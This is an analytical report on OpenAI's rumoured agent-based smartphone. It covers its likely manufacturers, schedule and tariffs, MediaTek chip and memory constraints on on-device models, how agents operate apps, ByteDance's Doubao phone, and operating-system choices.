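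FIH Mobile's American operations repair and refurbish devices for phone brands and mobile networks and do some manufacturing. The company is adding capacity in Texas, and the products it wants to make at its Texas and Mexico sites include consumer, medical and car electronics. But it has not described a production line in the United States that could make millions of phones.

In its January 2026 request for proposals, OpenAI set out a ten-year plan to move significant portions of its device and data-centre manufacturing to the United States. For consumer devices, it asked for sites that could handle work including final assembly, circuit boards, displays and advanced chips, but it did not mention phones by name. Companies had until June 2026 to send a first proposal of up to 25 pages, covering topics such as automation, cost compared with factories abroad and ways to reduce the effect of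 tariffs. OpenAI planned to choose suppliers by March 2027 and begin joint planning in April, although it expected some partnerships to start earlier.

On this timetable, the first phones are unlikely to come from a new American factory. If planning starts in April 2027, a launch late that year would leave only months to equip a plant, train workers and run trial builds. A launch in 2028 would be more feasible. OpenAI could also start production in Vietnam and move some of it later, which would fit a ten-year plan better. Motorola tried assembling phones in America in 2013, when it opened a plant near Fort Worth, Texas, to make its Moto X. Sales were weak, costs were higher than in Asia, and Motorola closed the plant the next year.

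US tariffs could affect where the phone is assembled, but they have been hard to predict. In April 2025 the US government exempted smartphones from its new country-by-country tariffs. Phones from China, but not those from Vietnam or India, still faced a separate 20% tariff, which the government cut to 10% that November. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, and the government turned to other trade laws. FIH Mobile still listed US tariffs as a risk in August 2026 and gave them as a reason for expanding outside China. Its American sales in early 2026 looked weak compared with those in the spring of 2025, when customers rushed to import goods before expected tariffs took effect.

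OpenAI's phones would face the tariff rate in force when they reach American customs, perhaps in late 2027 or 2028. The tariff applies to the declared import value, which is normally well below the shop price. A 10% tariff on a phone declared at $400 would cost OpenAI $40, or $80 million for two million phones. Vietnam would be cheaper than China if the tariff applied only to Chinese goods. A tariff on phones from every country would remove that advantage. At $40 a phone, it would make Texas more attractive than Vietnam only if assembly in Texas cost less than $40 more per phone.

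### The data-centre agreement with Foxconn

Foxconn's only publicly confirmed agreement with OpenAI covers data-centre equipment, not phones. Under the collaboration, which OpenAI announced on 20 November 2025, the companies are to jointly design several generations of data-centre racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers along with their power, cooling and network connections. Foxconn is also to make cabling, networking, cooling and power equipment in the United States, and the companies want to use more American suppliers. The agreement does not commit OpenAI to buying any racks.

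The announcement does not cover phones or other consumer devices, and does not mention FIH Mobile. Foxconn makes its AI servers mainly through other subsidiaries, with different engineers and factories. The January reports nevertheless linked the two businesses. iClarified wrote that Foxconn already handled OpenAI's AI servers and would now make its consumer devices too. Foxconn may well build servers that OpenAI uses, since it supplies many cloud companies. The agreement also gives executives at both companies a reason to talk regularly, which could help FIH Mobile be considered for the phone. FIH Mobile would still have to win the order on price, quality and location. Luxshare's reported return as maker of the speaker suggests that OpenAI's data-centre relationship with Foxconn does not determine who gets its device orders.

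## The processor, memory and camera

Nearly every reported detail of the phone's hardware comes from one post by Kuo on X on 5 May 2026. The November reports added no specifications, as Keverenge noted, and OpenAI has published none, according to SmartArena. Kuo's main claim was that the phone would use a customised version of MediaTek's Dimensity 9600, a system-on-chip that combines the general processor, graphics, AI and camera circuits. He also listed LPDDR6 memory, UFS 5.0 storage and two security features.

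### From two chip companies to one

Accounts of Kuo's April post differ on the roles of the two chipmakers involved, Taiwan's MediaTek and its American rival Qualcomm. Fortune (2026) wrote that they were jointly designing one custom chip, while Android Authority's *OpenAI may be planning a 2028 smartphone push with custom chips* (2026) reported only that OpenAI was working with both. The second account is more plausible, since direct competitors rarely share designs and a brand often has two suppliers develop competing proposals before choosing one.

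By 5 May, Kuo considered MediaTek the leading candidate to supply the processor, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI might be fast-tracking its AI phone* (2026). Some articles, including Saleem's *OpenAI Picks MediaTek Over Qualcomm For Its First Smartphone*, presented this as a decision. MediaTek could still lose, and Qualcomm could also supply a later model.

Qualcomm may have other work with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Fortune that the company was working with "pretty much all" of the AI companies trying to replace the smartphone, including OpenAI. But he was talking about wearables such as glasses, pins and pendants, and Fortune recorded the interview before Kuo's April post, so his comment tells us little about the phone.

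MediaTek has supplied chips to Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and it also designs custom chips for other companies. TechSpot's *MediaTek goes all-in on flagships with its first 2nm smartphone chip* (2026) reports that MediaTek expected to start mass production of an AI accelerator for a large American cloud company in the last quarter of 2026. MediaTek could therefore plausibly design a custom chip for OpenAI, but it did not name any phone maker when it launched its new chips in September.

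### Which Dimensity 9600?

The chip was not yet a product when Kuo wrote about it. Saleem expected a standard version and a Pro version but could not tell which one OpenAI would customise. According to a collection of leaks that Gizmochina (2026) published later in May, only the Pro would use LPDDR6 memory and UFS 5.0 storage, and the standard chip would use older types of both.

MediaTek (2026) announced the Dimensity 9600 Pro on 15 September. Its companion was the Dimensity 9600M, not a plain Dimensity 9600. TechSpot describes the 9600M as a 3-nanometre chip for a wider range of phones. The launch text in *MediaTek发布天玑9600 Pro，卓越AI 重构强悍冷劲旗舰体验* (辛, 2026) mentions LPDDR6 and UFS 5.0 only for the Pro, which is also the only one of the two chips made on a 2-nanometre process. If Kuo is right about the parts, OpenAI's chip would be related to the Pro.

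The process is the manufacturing method of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips MediaTek designs. "2 nanometres" is a product name and doesn't measure any particular part of the chip. A newer process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy for each calculation, which helps a phone that has to run AI models on battery power. Kuo named N2P, a refinement of TSMC's first 2-nanometre process, N2. La Rocco's *Dimensity 9600 Pro* says the launched chip uses N2, as does Apple's A20 Pro in the latest iPhones. OpenAI's version might use the newer process, or one of the two labels might be imprecise. N2P is only about 5% faster than N2, so an owner would be unlikely to notice the difference.

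It is also unclear how much OpenAI would customise the chip. The options range from MediaTek selling it a standard 9600 Pro with different low-level software to OpenAI paying for new circuits. Android Authority guessed in April that a custom chip would give more of its area to AI circuits and less to general speed, as Google's Pixel chips do. It also noted that AI models not adapted to those circuits fall back on the general or graphics processor, which then can't be too weak. OpenAI could avoid this problem by running only its own models.

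The schedule limits how much MediaTek can change the chip for OpenAI. MediaTek's *Press Room* lists a September 2025 announcement that the company had developed a chip on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, a year before the 9600 Pro launched. If new circuits for OpenAI also needed about a year, MediaTek would have had to finish designing them by mid-2026 for the phone to enter mass production in the first half of 2027. Kuo's 2027 date therefore suggests modest changes to an existing chip. His original date of 2028 would leave time for larger ones.

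Kuo's list also closely matches the 9600 Pro, which has LPDDR6, UFS 5.0, two AI processors and one of the two security features he named. Anyone who knew MediaTek's plans in May could have written most of the list without knowing anything about OpenAI. The September launch showed that Kuo had good information about the chip, but gave no evidence that OpenAI had ordered it.

### The camera

Kuo called the image signal processor the headline feature, according to Android Authority. This part of the chip turns raw readings from the camera sensor into a picture by removing noise, correcting colour and balancing light and dark areas. OpenAI's version would reportedly have better high dynamic range (HDR), the ability to record detail in very bright and very dark areas in the same picture. Phones usually do this by merging a short exposure, which keeps bright areas from turning white, with a longer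 one that brings out the shadows.

An agent phone is one whose user mainly gives tasks to an AI agent instead of opening apps one by one. It would often have to act on whatever its camera had just recorded, whereas a person who takes a bad photo can take another. If the owner asks when a shop closes and sunlight on the window has washed out the notice in the image, even an excellent AI model can't read it.

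The 9600 Pro already has a strong dynamic range, which is the ratio between the brightest and darkest detail it can capture. *MediaTek pushes Dimensity 9600 Pro into agentic AI* (Peddie, 2026) gives the range for 4K video as 100 decibels, or 100,000 to 1. 辛 gives 17 EV, a photographic unit in which each step doubles the light. That is about 131,000 to 1, so the two figures describe nearly the same capability. Peddie adds that the image signal processor connects directly to the AI circuits.

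"Enhanced" could mean better than MediaTek's 2025 chip, in which case every phone with a 9600 Pro would have the improvement. It could also refer to a change OpenAI requested. For example, phones normally sharpen pictures and strengthen colours to please people, but an AI model might do better with plainer, smaller images that take less power to process. No source reports such a change, but the image signal processor is the item on Kuo's list most likely to contain something only OpenAI would have.

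Phones spend much of the day in pockets and bags, where even a better camera would record nothing useful. During those hours, the AI would depend on sound, location, messages and the calendar.

### Two AI processors

A neural processing unit, or NPU, is a set of circuits built to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the work of running an AI model. Kuo expects the phone to have two, for different kinds of tasks. According to 辛, the larger NPU in the 9600 Pro handles language models and other heavy work, while the smaller one works with a low-power sensor hub and can stay on all the time.

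A phone would need both to conserve its battery. A typical flagship battery of 5,000 milliamp-hours holds about 19 watt-hours. If the small NPU drew 0.05 watts while it monitored for requests or changes in the owner's surroundings, it would use 1.2 watt-hours over 24 hours, or 6% of the battery. An AI processor that drew 1 watt all day would empty the battery in 19 hours, even with the screen off. The small one therefore stays on and wakes the large one when needed.

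Two NPUs would not distinguish OpenAI's phone from others. MediaTek's 2025 flagship chip already had two, as the title of TechInsights' *Dimensity 9500 Debuts Arm C1 Cores and Dual-NPU* (2025) indicates, and Android Authority mentions a similar always-on feature in Qualcomm's chips. MediaTek says the small NPU in the 9600 Pro uses 40% less power than the previous one, a benefit to any brand that buys the chip.

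### Memory and storage

LPDDR6 is a new standard for working memory, which holds the programs and AI models a phone is using. Its advantage over the previous standard, LPDDR5X, is higher bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver to the chip each second. La Rocco reports that MediaTek advertises 33% more bandwidth than the Dimensity 9500 had with LPDDR5X.

UFS 5.0 is a standard for storage, which keeps files when the phone is off. It doubles the speed of UFS 4.0 and can reach 10.8 gigabytes per second (GB/s). At that speed, a phone could load a 4 GB AI model into working memory in about 0.4 seconds, compared with about 0.7 seconds with UFS 4.0. Loading speed matters if the phone has several models and can't hold them all in memory at once. MediaTek promoted the Dimensity 9500 by saying that faster memory and storage loaded large AI models up to 40% sooner.

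As with the NPUs, other 2027 phones built on the 9600 Pro could have both parts. But their makers may choose not to pay for them, since the chip supports LPDDR6 without requiring it and memory was expensive in 2026. Saleem quotes Kuo as saying OpenAI wants these parts "to ease memory bottlenecks".

### How memory limits an AI model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the chip normally has to use all of the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. These take up gigabytes, while the fast memory built into the 9600 Pro holds just 34.5 megabytes. The chip therefore has to fetch the parameters from working memory again for every token, which sets a ceiling on speed:

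tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read for each token

A phone with 80 GB/s of memory bandwidth can run a 2 GB model at no more than about 40 tokens a second. A faster NPU would not raise that limit, because it would still have to wait for data from memory.

The LPDDR5X in La Rocco's comparison makes 10,667 million transfers a second. Flagship phones usually move 8 bytes per transfer, which gives about 85 GB/s. Adding MediaTek's 33% gives about 114 GB/s for LPDDR6. The table applies both figures to models of different sizes, assuming four bits per parameter, a common level of compression on phones.

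| Model | Memory occupied | Read per token | Ceiling with LPDDR5X | Ceiling with LPDDR6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 2 GB | 2 GB | 43 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 4 GB | 21 tokens/s | 28 tokens/s |
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 15 GB | 6 tokens/s | 8 tokens/s |
| gpt-oss-20b (21 billion, 3.6 billion used per token) | 10.5 GB | 1.8 GB | 47 tokens/s | 63 tokens/s |

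The last row is a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. This makes it as fast as a much smaller model, but the phone still has to keep the whole model in memory because it can't predict which groups the next token will need. OpenAI recommended running it on a device with 16 GB of memory. 辛 reports that the 9600 Pro can run mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size would need 15 GB, in addition to the memory the phone needs for everything else.

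Real phones come fairly close to these ceilings. Apple reported in 2024 that its model of about 3 billion parameters generated 30 tokens a second on an iPhone 15 Pro. The model took up roughly 1.4 GB and the phone's memory delivers about 51 GB/s, so the ceiling was about 37 tokens a second and Apple reached four-fifths of it.

MediaTek's 2026 measurements fit the same pattern. The Dimensity 9600 Pro's NPU has twice the four-bit computing capacity of the 9500's, but it generates tokens only 40% faster. That is much closer to the 33% increase in memory bandwidth than to the doubling of computing capacity. Better compression or more efficient software could account for the remaining few per cent. The figures are MediaTek's own, but a company selling a faster NPU would have little reason to understate its effect.

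A phone can read a request faster than it can write a reply, because the chip can process many input tokens each time it fetches the parameters. Google reported in March 2025 that Gemma 3 1B, a small model that takes up 529 megabytes, could read up to 2,585 tokens a second on a phone. Even with 85 GB/s of bandwidth, the same model could write at most about 160 tokens a second. A faster NPU does help with reading, and MediaTek claims a 51% gain there. An agent would benefit, since it has to read screens, emails and web pages before it can act on them.

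In practice, longer tasks lower the ceiling on tokens per second. A model keeps a record of everything it has read and written so far, and the chip has to fetch that record along with the parameters for each token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model, the record grows to about 4.2 GB after 32,000 tokens if the phone stores it at the usual 16 bits per number. That is more than the 4 GB of compressed parameters, and it would cut the LPDDR6 ceiling from 28 tokens a second to 14. Agents tend to run into this problem because their tasks have many steps. The 9600 Pro supports hybrid attention, a design in which many of a model's layers keep a much smaller record.

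The other is speculative decoding, which can exceed the ceiling. A tiny model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all while fetching its parameters only once. The gain depends on how many of those tokens are right, so it is larger for predictable text than for difficult reasoning.

### Small models on the phone, large ones in the cloud

Kuo expects the phone to run small models itself and send harder tasks to OpenAI's data centres. Android Authority pointed out that today's best Android phones already divide AI work this way. It also reported that in April Kuo named power consumption, "memory hierarchy management" and running basic small models as the main considerations in the chip's design. The memory hierarchy is the phone's layers of memory, from the small, fast memory on the chip to the large, slow storage.

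Memory capacity alone rules out the largest models. OpenAI does not disclose the size of its best ones, but Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they would take up 500 GB, more than the total storage of many phones. Flagship phones commonly have 12 or 16 GB of working memory, and the operating system and open apps need several gigabytes of that. A model of 4 to 8 billion parameters fits comfortably, while gpt-oss-20b would leave almost no memory for anything else.

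Delay matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. People read at about five tokens a second, so 28 tokens a second is plenty for a written answer. But an agent may write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts, which would take 71 seconds at that speed. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, has about 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 70 times as much as a phone with LPDDR6. A data centre can also fetch a model's parameters once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time, which reduces the memory traffic per request. A phone can't do this because it serves only one person.

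The battery is another limit. If the chip and memory together draw 5 watts while running the 8-billion-parameter model at its ceiling of 28 tokens a second, those 2,000 tokens would use about 0.1 watt-hours, or 0.5% of the battery. An agent that did this 100 times a day would use half the battery. Nearly all of this energy becomes heat, and a phone has no fan. After a few minutes of heavy work, most phones slow their chips down to keep the case from getting too hot to hold, so speeds measured in short tests overstate what an agent would get in a long task.

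Sending everything to the cloud has drawbacks too. The agent would stop working without a connection, the network would delay each request, and OpenAI would have to pay for the computing. Video would be the hardest to send. A modest stream of 4 megabits a second uses 1.8 GB an hour, which few mobile plans would allow all day, and sending it would use a lot of the phone's power. On-device inference, or running an AI model on the phone itself, can also reduce the amount of data that leaves the phone, according to TechSpot.

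It would make sense for the phone to handle work that is constant, private or urgent. It could turn speech into text, pick out the few camera frames worth examining and carry out simple commands, such as setting a timer. A request to rearrange a trip after a cancelled flight would go to a larger model in the cloud, which could plan the steps. The small model on the phone might also select which requests to send, but this is risky because a weak model may fail to detect that a task is too hard for it.

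This division will probably shift as small models improve. A future model that did the same work with half the parameters would run twice as fast on the same phone and need half the memory. OpenAI trains its own models, so it could design one to fit its phone's memory, as Apple does. Even without a custom chip, that would give OpenAI an advantage over a brand that buys the same MediaTek chip but depends on another company for its AI.

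### What remains unknown

No report gives the screen's size or confirms that the screen would look like an ordinary phone's. The battery capacity, amount of memory and storage, number of cameras, design and price are also unknown.

The amount of memory would be the best clue to OpenAI's plans. With 12 GB, the phone would have to rely on the cloud for most agent tasks, much like existing phones. With 24 GB, it could keep a model like gpt-oss-20b loaded at all times and do a good deal more offline.

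## An agent in place of apps: operating system, access and security

Any brand can buy a MediaTek chip, so the hardware alone doesn't explain why OpenAI would make a phone. Kuo's explanation is that people want to get tasks done rather than use many apps, and an AI agent could do many of those tasks for them. He made this argument in an April post, which MacDailyNews' *OpenAI secretly developing an Agentic AI smartphone to take on iPhone, Android* (2026) reproduces. He also drew a home screen for such a phone next to an iPhone's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's first hardware play might be a phone* describes Kuo's screen as a stream of agent tasks in place of the grid of app icons. The drawing is Kuo's own concept, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI plans to design.

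### Does an agent need its own phone?

Kuo's case for a phone rests on three premises:

1. An agent needs to know the user's current situation, or context.
2. No device except a phone can follow that situation in full, from where its owner is to what they are doing and whom they are talking to.
3. A complete agent service requires control of both the operating system and the hardware.

How much context an agent needs depends on the task. It can research a holiday or tidy a spreadsheet without knowing where its user is, and OpenAI already sells agents that work this way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented one that navigated websites on its own computer. A year later, people could start and manage these tasks from a phone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working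 after the user closes the chat. Each Dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026).

Online accounts also hold much of a person's context. iCloud users have been able to connect their email and calendar to ChatGPT since 27 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A cloud agent with that access can move a meeting, but the email and calendar don't show that the user has just missed a train. Such live context matters most for unrequested help, because the agent has to choose when to offer it.

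Kuo's claim that only a phone captures the user's full state is too strong. Qualcomm's Amon told Fortune about an alternative in which glasses capture what the wearer sees, earbuds pick up what the wearer hears, and an agent works across all the devices. Qualcomm sells chips for such devices, so Amon has an interest in their success, but the glasses and earbuds would keep working while the phone was in a pocket. A weaker claim would be enough for Kuo's argument. A phone probably holds more information about its owner than any other single device, because it combines location with messages, calls, photos and payments.

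The premise about control matters most, because without it OpenAI could just improve its app. On Android, people have been able to make ChatGPT their default assistant since 2025, but it has less access to the phone than Google's Gemini, according to Le Monde Informatique's *ChatGPT esquisse les contours d’un OS pour smartphone* (2026). For now it can only talk and answer in text, but that may change soon. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android, with ability to make calls*, examined unreleased code in a November version of the app and found permission requests for placing calls, looking up contacts, reading and sending texts, and controlling music. Another feature would read the screen again each time the user asked about it. A setting called "useDotAsAssistant" suggests that a Dot could become the phone's assistant, though OpenAI may never release any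 of these features.

Android therefore gives an outside company more access than Kuo's premise implies, but Google sets the terms. An app needs default status to access texts (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT for Android Test Code Points to Calls, Texts and Screen Reading*). Google's Play Store rules also forbid ordinary apps from using Android's accessibility tools, which can read and tap any screen, to plan and carry out actions autonomously.

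Apple gives apps less access, so an iPhone app can't read the owner's texts or press buttons in other apps. Siri is the default assistant in iOS 27, Apple's current iPhone software, but users can switch to ChatGPT inside the Siri app, as Mendes (2026) explains in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Rumored ‘AI Agent Phone’ Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* suggests that OpenAI may want its own phone more because Apple chose Gemini over ChatGPT for Siri.

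Sacra's *OS Level Control for AI Agents* argues for building AI agents into the operating system rather than into apps. An ordinary app can access only its own contents and whatever other apps choose to share, while an operating system can follow everything a person opens, reads and compares. The piece draws on Sacra's *Sam Hall, CEO of Wafer, on AI agent form factors*, an interview with the head of a start-up building an AI operating system from Android's code. Hall has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the technical point is correct.

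An agent needs permission from whoever controls the operating system, but one company doesn't have to own the agent, the operating system and the hardware. Google's agent works on phones that Samsung builds, and ByteDance got deep access to a ZTE phone as a partner. Apple and Google have their own agents to promote, so OpenAI has reason to doubt that they will ever treat it equally. A partnership with another phone maker, or regulation, could also give it access. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google should give rival AI services the Android features that Gemini uses.

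### What OpenAI's executives have said

Altman's April post about rethinking operating systems fits Kuo's argument but does not mention a phone. According to the July overview on 凤凰网, Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice-president of hardware, said in a talk at Stanford that phones were not designed for agents, because people use them in sessions, opening an app, doing one thing and closing it. An agent that works all day has no such sessions. Ho reportedly added that an agent must have full permissions in the operating system to know the user's current state.

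These comments closely match Kuo's premises, but they are weaker evidence of a phone than Ho's title suggests. Ho works on large-scale computing systems, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*, and OpenAI (2026) presents him as the executive behind Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. Tan leads the consumer devices. The published account of the talk is also second-hand. It reports a senior OpenAI engineer's views on phones, and the device team may or may not be building what he describes.

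### Booking a table from a message

Suppose a friend sends a message suggesting dinner on Thursday at "that Thai place near you", and mentions that Omar is coming too. On an ordinary phone the owner would switch between messages, a calendar, a map and a booking app. An agent phone might handle it like this:

1. A small model on the phone reads the incoming message and recognises an invitation.
2. The agent works out the details. Thursday becomes a date, the party becomes three people, and old messages or location history identify the restaurant.
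3. It checks the calendar and finds that the owner is free from half past six.
4. It asks whether to book a table for three at seven. The request appears as a card on the home screen.
5. If the owner agrees, the agent contacts the booking service, finds that seven is full and asks about a quarter past.
6. It makes the booking, checks that a confirmation has arrived, adds the dinner to the calendar and drafts a reply to the friend.

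ChatGPT can already do a good deal of this if the owner copies the message into the app and has connected a calendar and a booking service. The agent phone would save the owner from starting the process and supplying the context, which is convenient, though perhaps only a small help for a single dinner. The Decoder doubts that agents yet have a compelling use beyond "nice to have" tasks such as booking a restaurant.

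The third premise also covers less of the task than it appears to. Control of the operating system gives the agent access to the message, the location history and the home screen, but reserving a table still depends on the restaurant's booking service, which runs on someone else's computers.

### Tapping the screen or calling an interface

An agent can use the booking service's app as a person would, by taking a screenshot, deciding where to tap, tapping, and taking another screenshot to check the result. Or it can call an interface, a set of commands that the service publishes for other programs. For example, the agent might send a command to find a table for three on Thursday at seven and get back a list of free times.

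Screen control works, in principle, with every app that a person can use, even if the developer has done nothing to support the agent. But it is slow, and at four seconds a step, a 14-step task takes almost a minute. A pop-up advert, a redesigned menu or a CAPTCHA can stop it, and many banking apps block screenshots.

An interface is faster and more exact, and a redesign of the app doesn't break it. But the service decides what the interface can do. A restaurant might offer one that supports new bookings but not changes, or might not offer one at all. The agent can also choose the wrong command or fill in the wrong date.

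Researchers have tested both methods. AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, has been the usual test for screen control. The best agent completed 31% of the tasks in 2024, and by late 2025 leading agents completed more than 90%. Later tests were harder. MobileWorld, from Alibaba researchers, has 201 tasks that average about 28 steps, twice as many as AndroidWorld's, and most involve more than one app. AndroidDaily, from the Chinese company StepFun, covers everyday phone use. MCPMark tests agents that work mostly through interfaces, but on office and programming services instead of phones.

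| Test | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Leading agents, late 2025 | Above 90% |
| AndroidDaily | StepFun's 8-billion-parameter model, December 2025 | 52.5% |
| MobileWorld | Best multi-part system, December 2025 | 51.7% |
| MobileWorld | Best single model, December 2025 | 20.9% |
| MobileWorld | Alibaba's GUI-Owl-1.5, February 2026 | 46.8% |
| MCPMark | GPT-5, September 2025 | 52.6% at the first attempt, 33.9% in all four of four attempts |

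The tasks differ too much for these figures to show which method is better, but they do show how errors add up. StepFun's model chose the right next action about 90% of the time in a separate test of single steps, yet finished only about half of the complete tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, its chance of finishing is 75% for a 14-step task and 57% for a 28-step task. Real agents can do better than this formula because they notice and correct some mistakes.

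The scores are also improving quickly, and the best single-model score on MobileWorld more than doubled in about two months. Agents at the end of 2026 run on much stronger models, and an OpenAI phone would use even later ones. In September 2026 the journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on Apple's new Siri, and *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) presented the results. If all the things counted in that title came from Pogue's test, at least 80% of his requests worked. But many everyday requests take only one or two steps, so the result is weak evidence of how well Siri handles long tasks.

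### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has already released an agent that can control the whole phone. A preview of the agent, called the Doubao phone assistant, went on sale on 1 December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that cost 3,499 yuan (about $500). The first batch, reportedly around 30,000 phones, sold out quickly.

ZTE built the assistant into its version of Android and gave it a system permission, unavailable to ordinary apps, that let it send taps to any app. The owner could ask it to compare prices across shopping apps, order food or answer messages. It worked on a virtual screen in the background, so the owner could keep using the phone. It stopped when a payment was needed and handed control back to the owner.

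Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged them out or warned of unusual activity when they used the assistant with it, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. People at WeChat told Chinese media that they had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security checks. Users reported similar trouble with Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and with several banking apps. On 5 December ByteDance announced that it would stop the assistant from operating banking and payment apps and from collecting reward points, and would restrict its use in some games.

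The dispute continued into 2026. In January Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, reportedly criticised sending images of a user's screen to the cloud as unsafe. Chinese media also reported that ByteDance and ZTE were preparing a second phone. Alibaba connected its Qwen chatbot to its own shopping, payment, travel and map services. Qwen could order a meal without tapping through an app, because Alibaba owned both the agent and the services.

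Owning the operating system would not have solved ByteDance's problem, since the assistant already had all the phone access it needed. The apps and the servers behind them could still detect or refuse it. Some of their reasons were good, since fraudsters also use automated taps and a bank can't easily tell a helpful agent from a thief's program. Other reasons were commercial, because an agent doesn't look at adverts or browse, and it can send its owner to a cheaper competitor.

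OpenAI might have an easier time outside China, where no single app is as dominant as WeChat. It also doesn't compete with most of the services its agent would use. But the same conflict exists there. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site for its users. Android Sage's *Would you buy a ChatGPT Phone?* (2026) argues that banks, insurers, employers and healthcare providers have no incentive to open their data to an OpenAI agent. That seems right for many banks but too pessimistic for restaurants, which want bookings from anyone. 凤凰网's overview considers access to other companies' services the main unknown about the phone, and notes that no platform has yet got agents to use them reliably.

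### How Google, Samsung and Apple let agents act

The established phone companies have mostly avoided ByteDance's problem by starting with apps that cooperate. In February 2026 Google announced that Gemini would carry out multi-step tasks on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, beginning with a limited set of food-delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and South Korea. Gemini operates the app in a separate window, where the user can watch or stop it. Google also offers developers AppFunctions, an interface that lets Android apps offer commands to an agent. The News International's *ChatGPT could soon take over more Android phone functions* (2026) describes the features in ChatGPT's unreleased code as an attempt to follow Google.

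Samsung relies on Gemini for this kind of automation. *Koniec z byciem tylko aplikacją na cudzym systemie* (Marteklas, 2026) mentions reports that Samsung plans a new version of its software centred on AI.

Apple has built its approach around interfaces. In July, a test version of iOS 27 let Siri pull information from other companies' apps, according to *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026). Apple released the finished software in September. At first, Siri could act only in certain categories, such as calendars and reminders. With iOS 27.3, almost any app will be able to define up to about 40 actions of its own, according to *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (TWiT.tv, 2026). Developers can also combine actions into multi-step skills. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that they have been able to test these internally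 since November but can't submit them to the App Store until spring.

By the time an OpenAI phone went on sale, many iPhone and Android apps would probably have commands that agents can call. The iPhone commands would be of no use to OpenAI, but the Android ones might be useful, because a company that sells an Android phone can give its own agent permission to call them. This is a practical reason to build the phone on Android.

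### Which operating system?

Nobody has reported which operating system OpenAI has chosen, or whether it has chosen one. TechSpot's *OpenAI is reportedly building a smartphone where AI agents replace apps* (2026) noted that Kuo didn't name one in April, and added that the phone would likely rely on an existing platform. In November, Keverenge called a customised Android "a natural starting point".

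Google publishes the basic Android system as open-source code, which anyone may use and change. A phone maker needs a licence to include the Play Store, Google Maps, Google Wallet and the background services that many apps depend on. OpenAI could also write a new operating system.

| Option | Apps | Payments | Google's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android with Google's services | Nearly all Android apps, through the Play Store | Google Wallet and most banking apps work | OpenAI signs a licence, and the phone has to pass compatibility tests |
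| Android's open-source code alone | Many apps run, but OpenAI needs its own store, and some apps need changes | No Google Wallet, and some banking apps refuse to run | No licence for Google's apps, so OpenAI can change what it likes |
| A new system | Developers have to write new versions, unless the phone can also run Android apps | OpenAI has to reach agreements with banks and card networks | None |

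Many banking apps check whether Google has certified the phone, and won't run if it hasn't. The check protects against tampered phones, but it also blocks untampered ones that lack Google's services. OpenAI could persuade banks one at a time to support its phone, as Huawei had to after US sanctions cut it off from Google in 2019, but few banks would hurry to support a phone with no customers yet.

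A new operating system looks very unlikely for a phone that might enter mass production in 2027. When Huawei dropped Android apps entirely with HarmonyOS NEXT in October 2024, the system launched with about 15,000 apps and smaller services, while the Play Store had well over a million apps. Huawei could drop Android apps because it already had a large and loyal market in China. Google took about five years to go from the first public code of its Fuchsia system to a product, a smart display released in 2021.

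The best argument for a new operating system is that an agent could reduce the need for apps. If the agent can order a taxi through an interface, the owner doesn't need the taxi app. But people also use phones to watch videos, play games and talk to friends on particular networks, and an agent can't do those things for them.

Google's licence used to be a bigger obstacle. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for making phone makers install its search and browser apps to get the Play Store, and partly for stopping them from selling phones with altered versions of Android. In September 2025 a US judge ruled that Google could not require phone makers to distribute Search, Chrome or Gemini in order to get the Play Store. Google has appealed. If the ruling stands, OpenAI could sell a phone in the United States with the Play Store but without Gemini.

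A licensed Android phone would probably give OpenAI most of what Kuo thinks it needs. The company that builds the system software can replace the home screen and give its own agent permissions that no downloaded app can have, within Google's compatibility rules. But OpenAI would then depend on Google, a direct competitor, for its app store and updates.

The security features Kuo listed in his May post include pKVM, which Google developed for Android. This is only weak evidence that the phone will run Android, because he may have been describing what the chip supports, and a new system based on Linux could also use pKVM.

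### Continuous sensing

An agent has to collect information continuously to always know its owner's situation. PetaPixel's *Open AI May Be Making a Phone That Moves Away From Apps* (2026) notes that OpenAI could learn more about people's behaviour by controlling the device than it does through an app. An app's operator learns what people type into it, while the maker of an agent phone could also learn what they read, whom they avoid calling and how long they hesitate before buying something.

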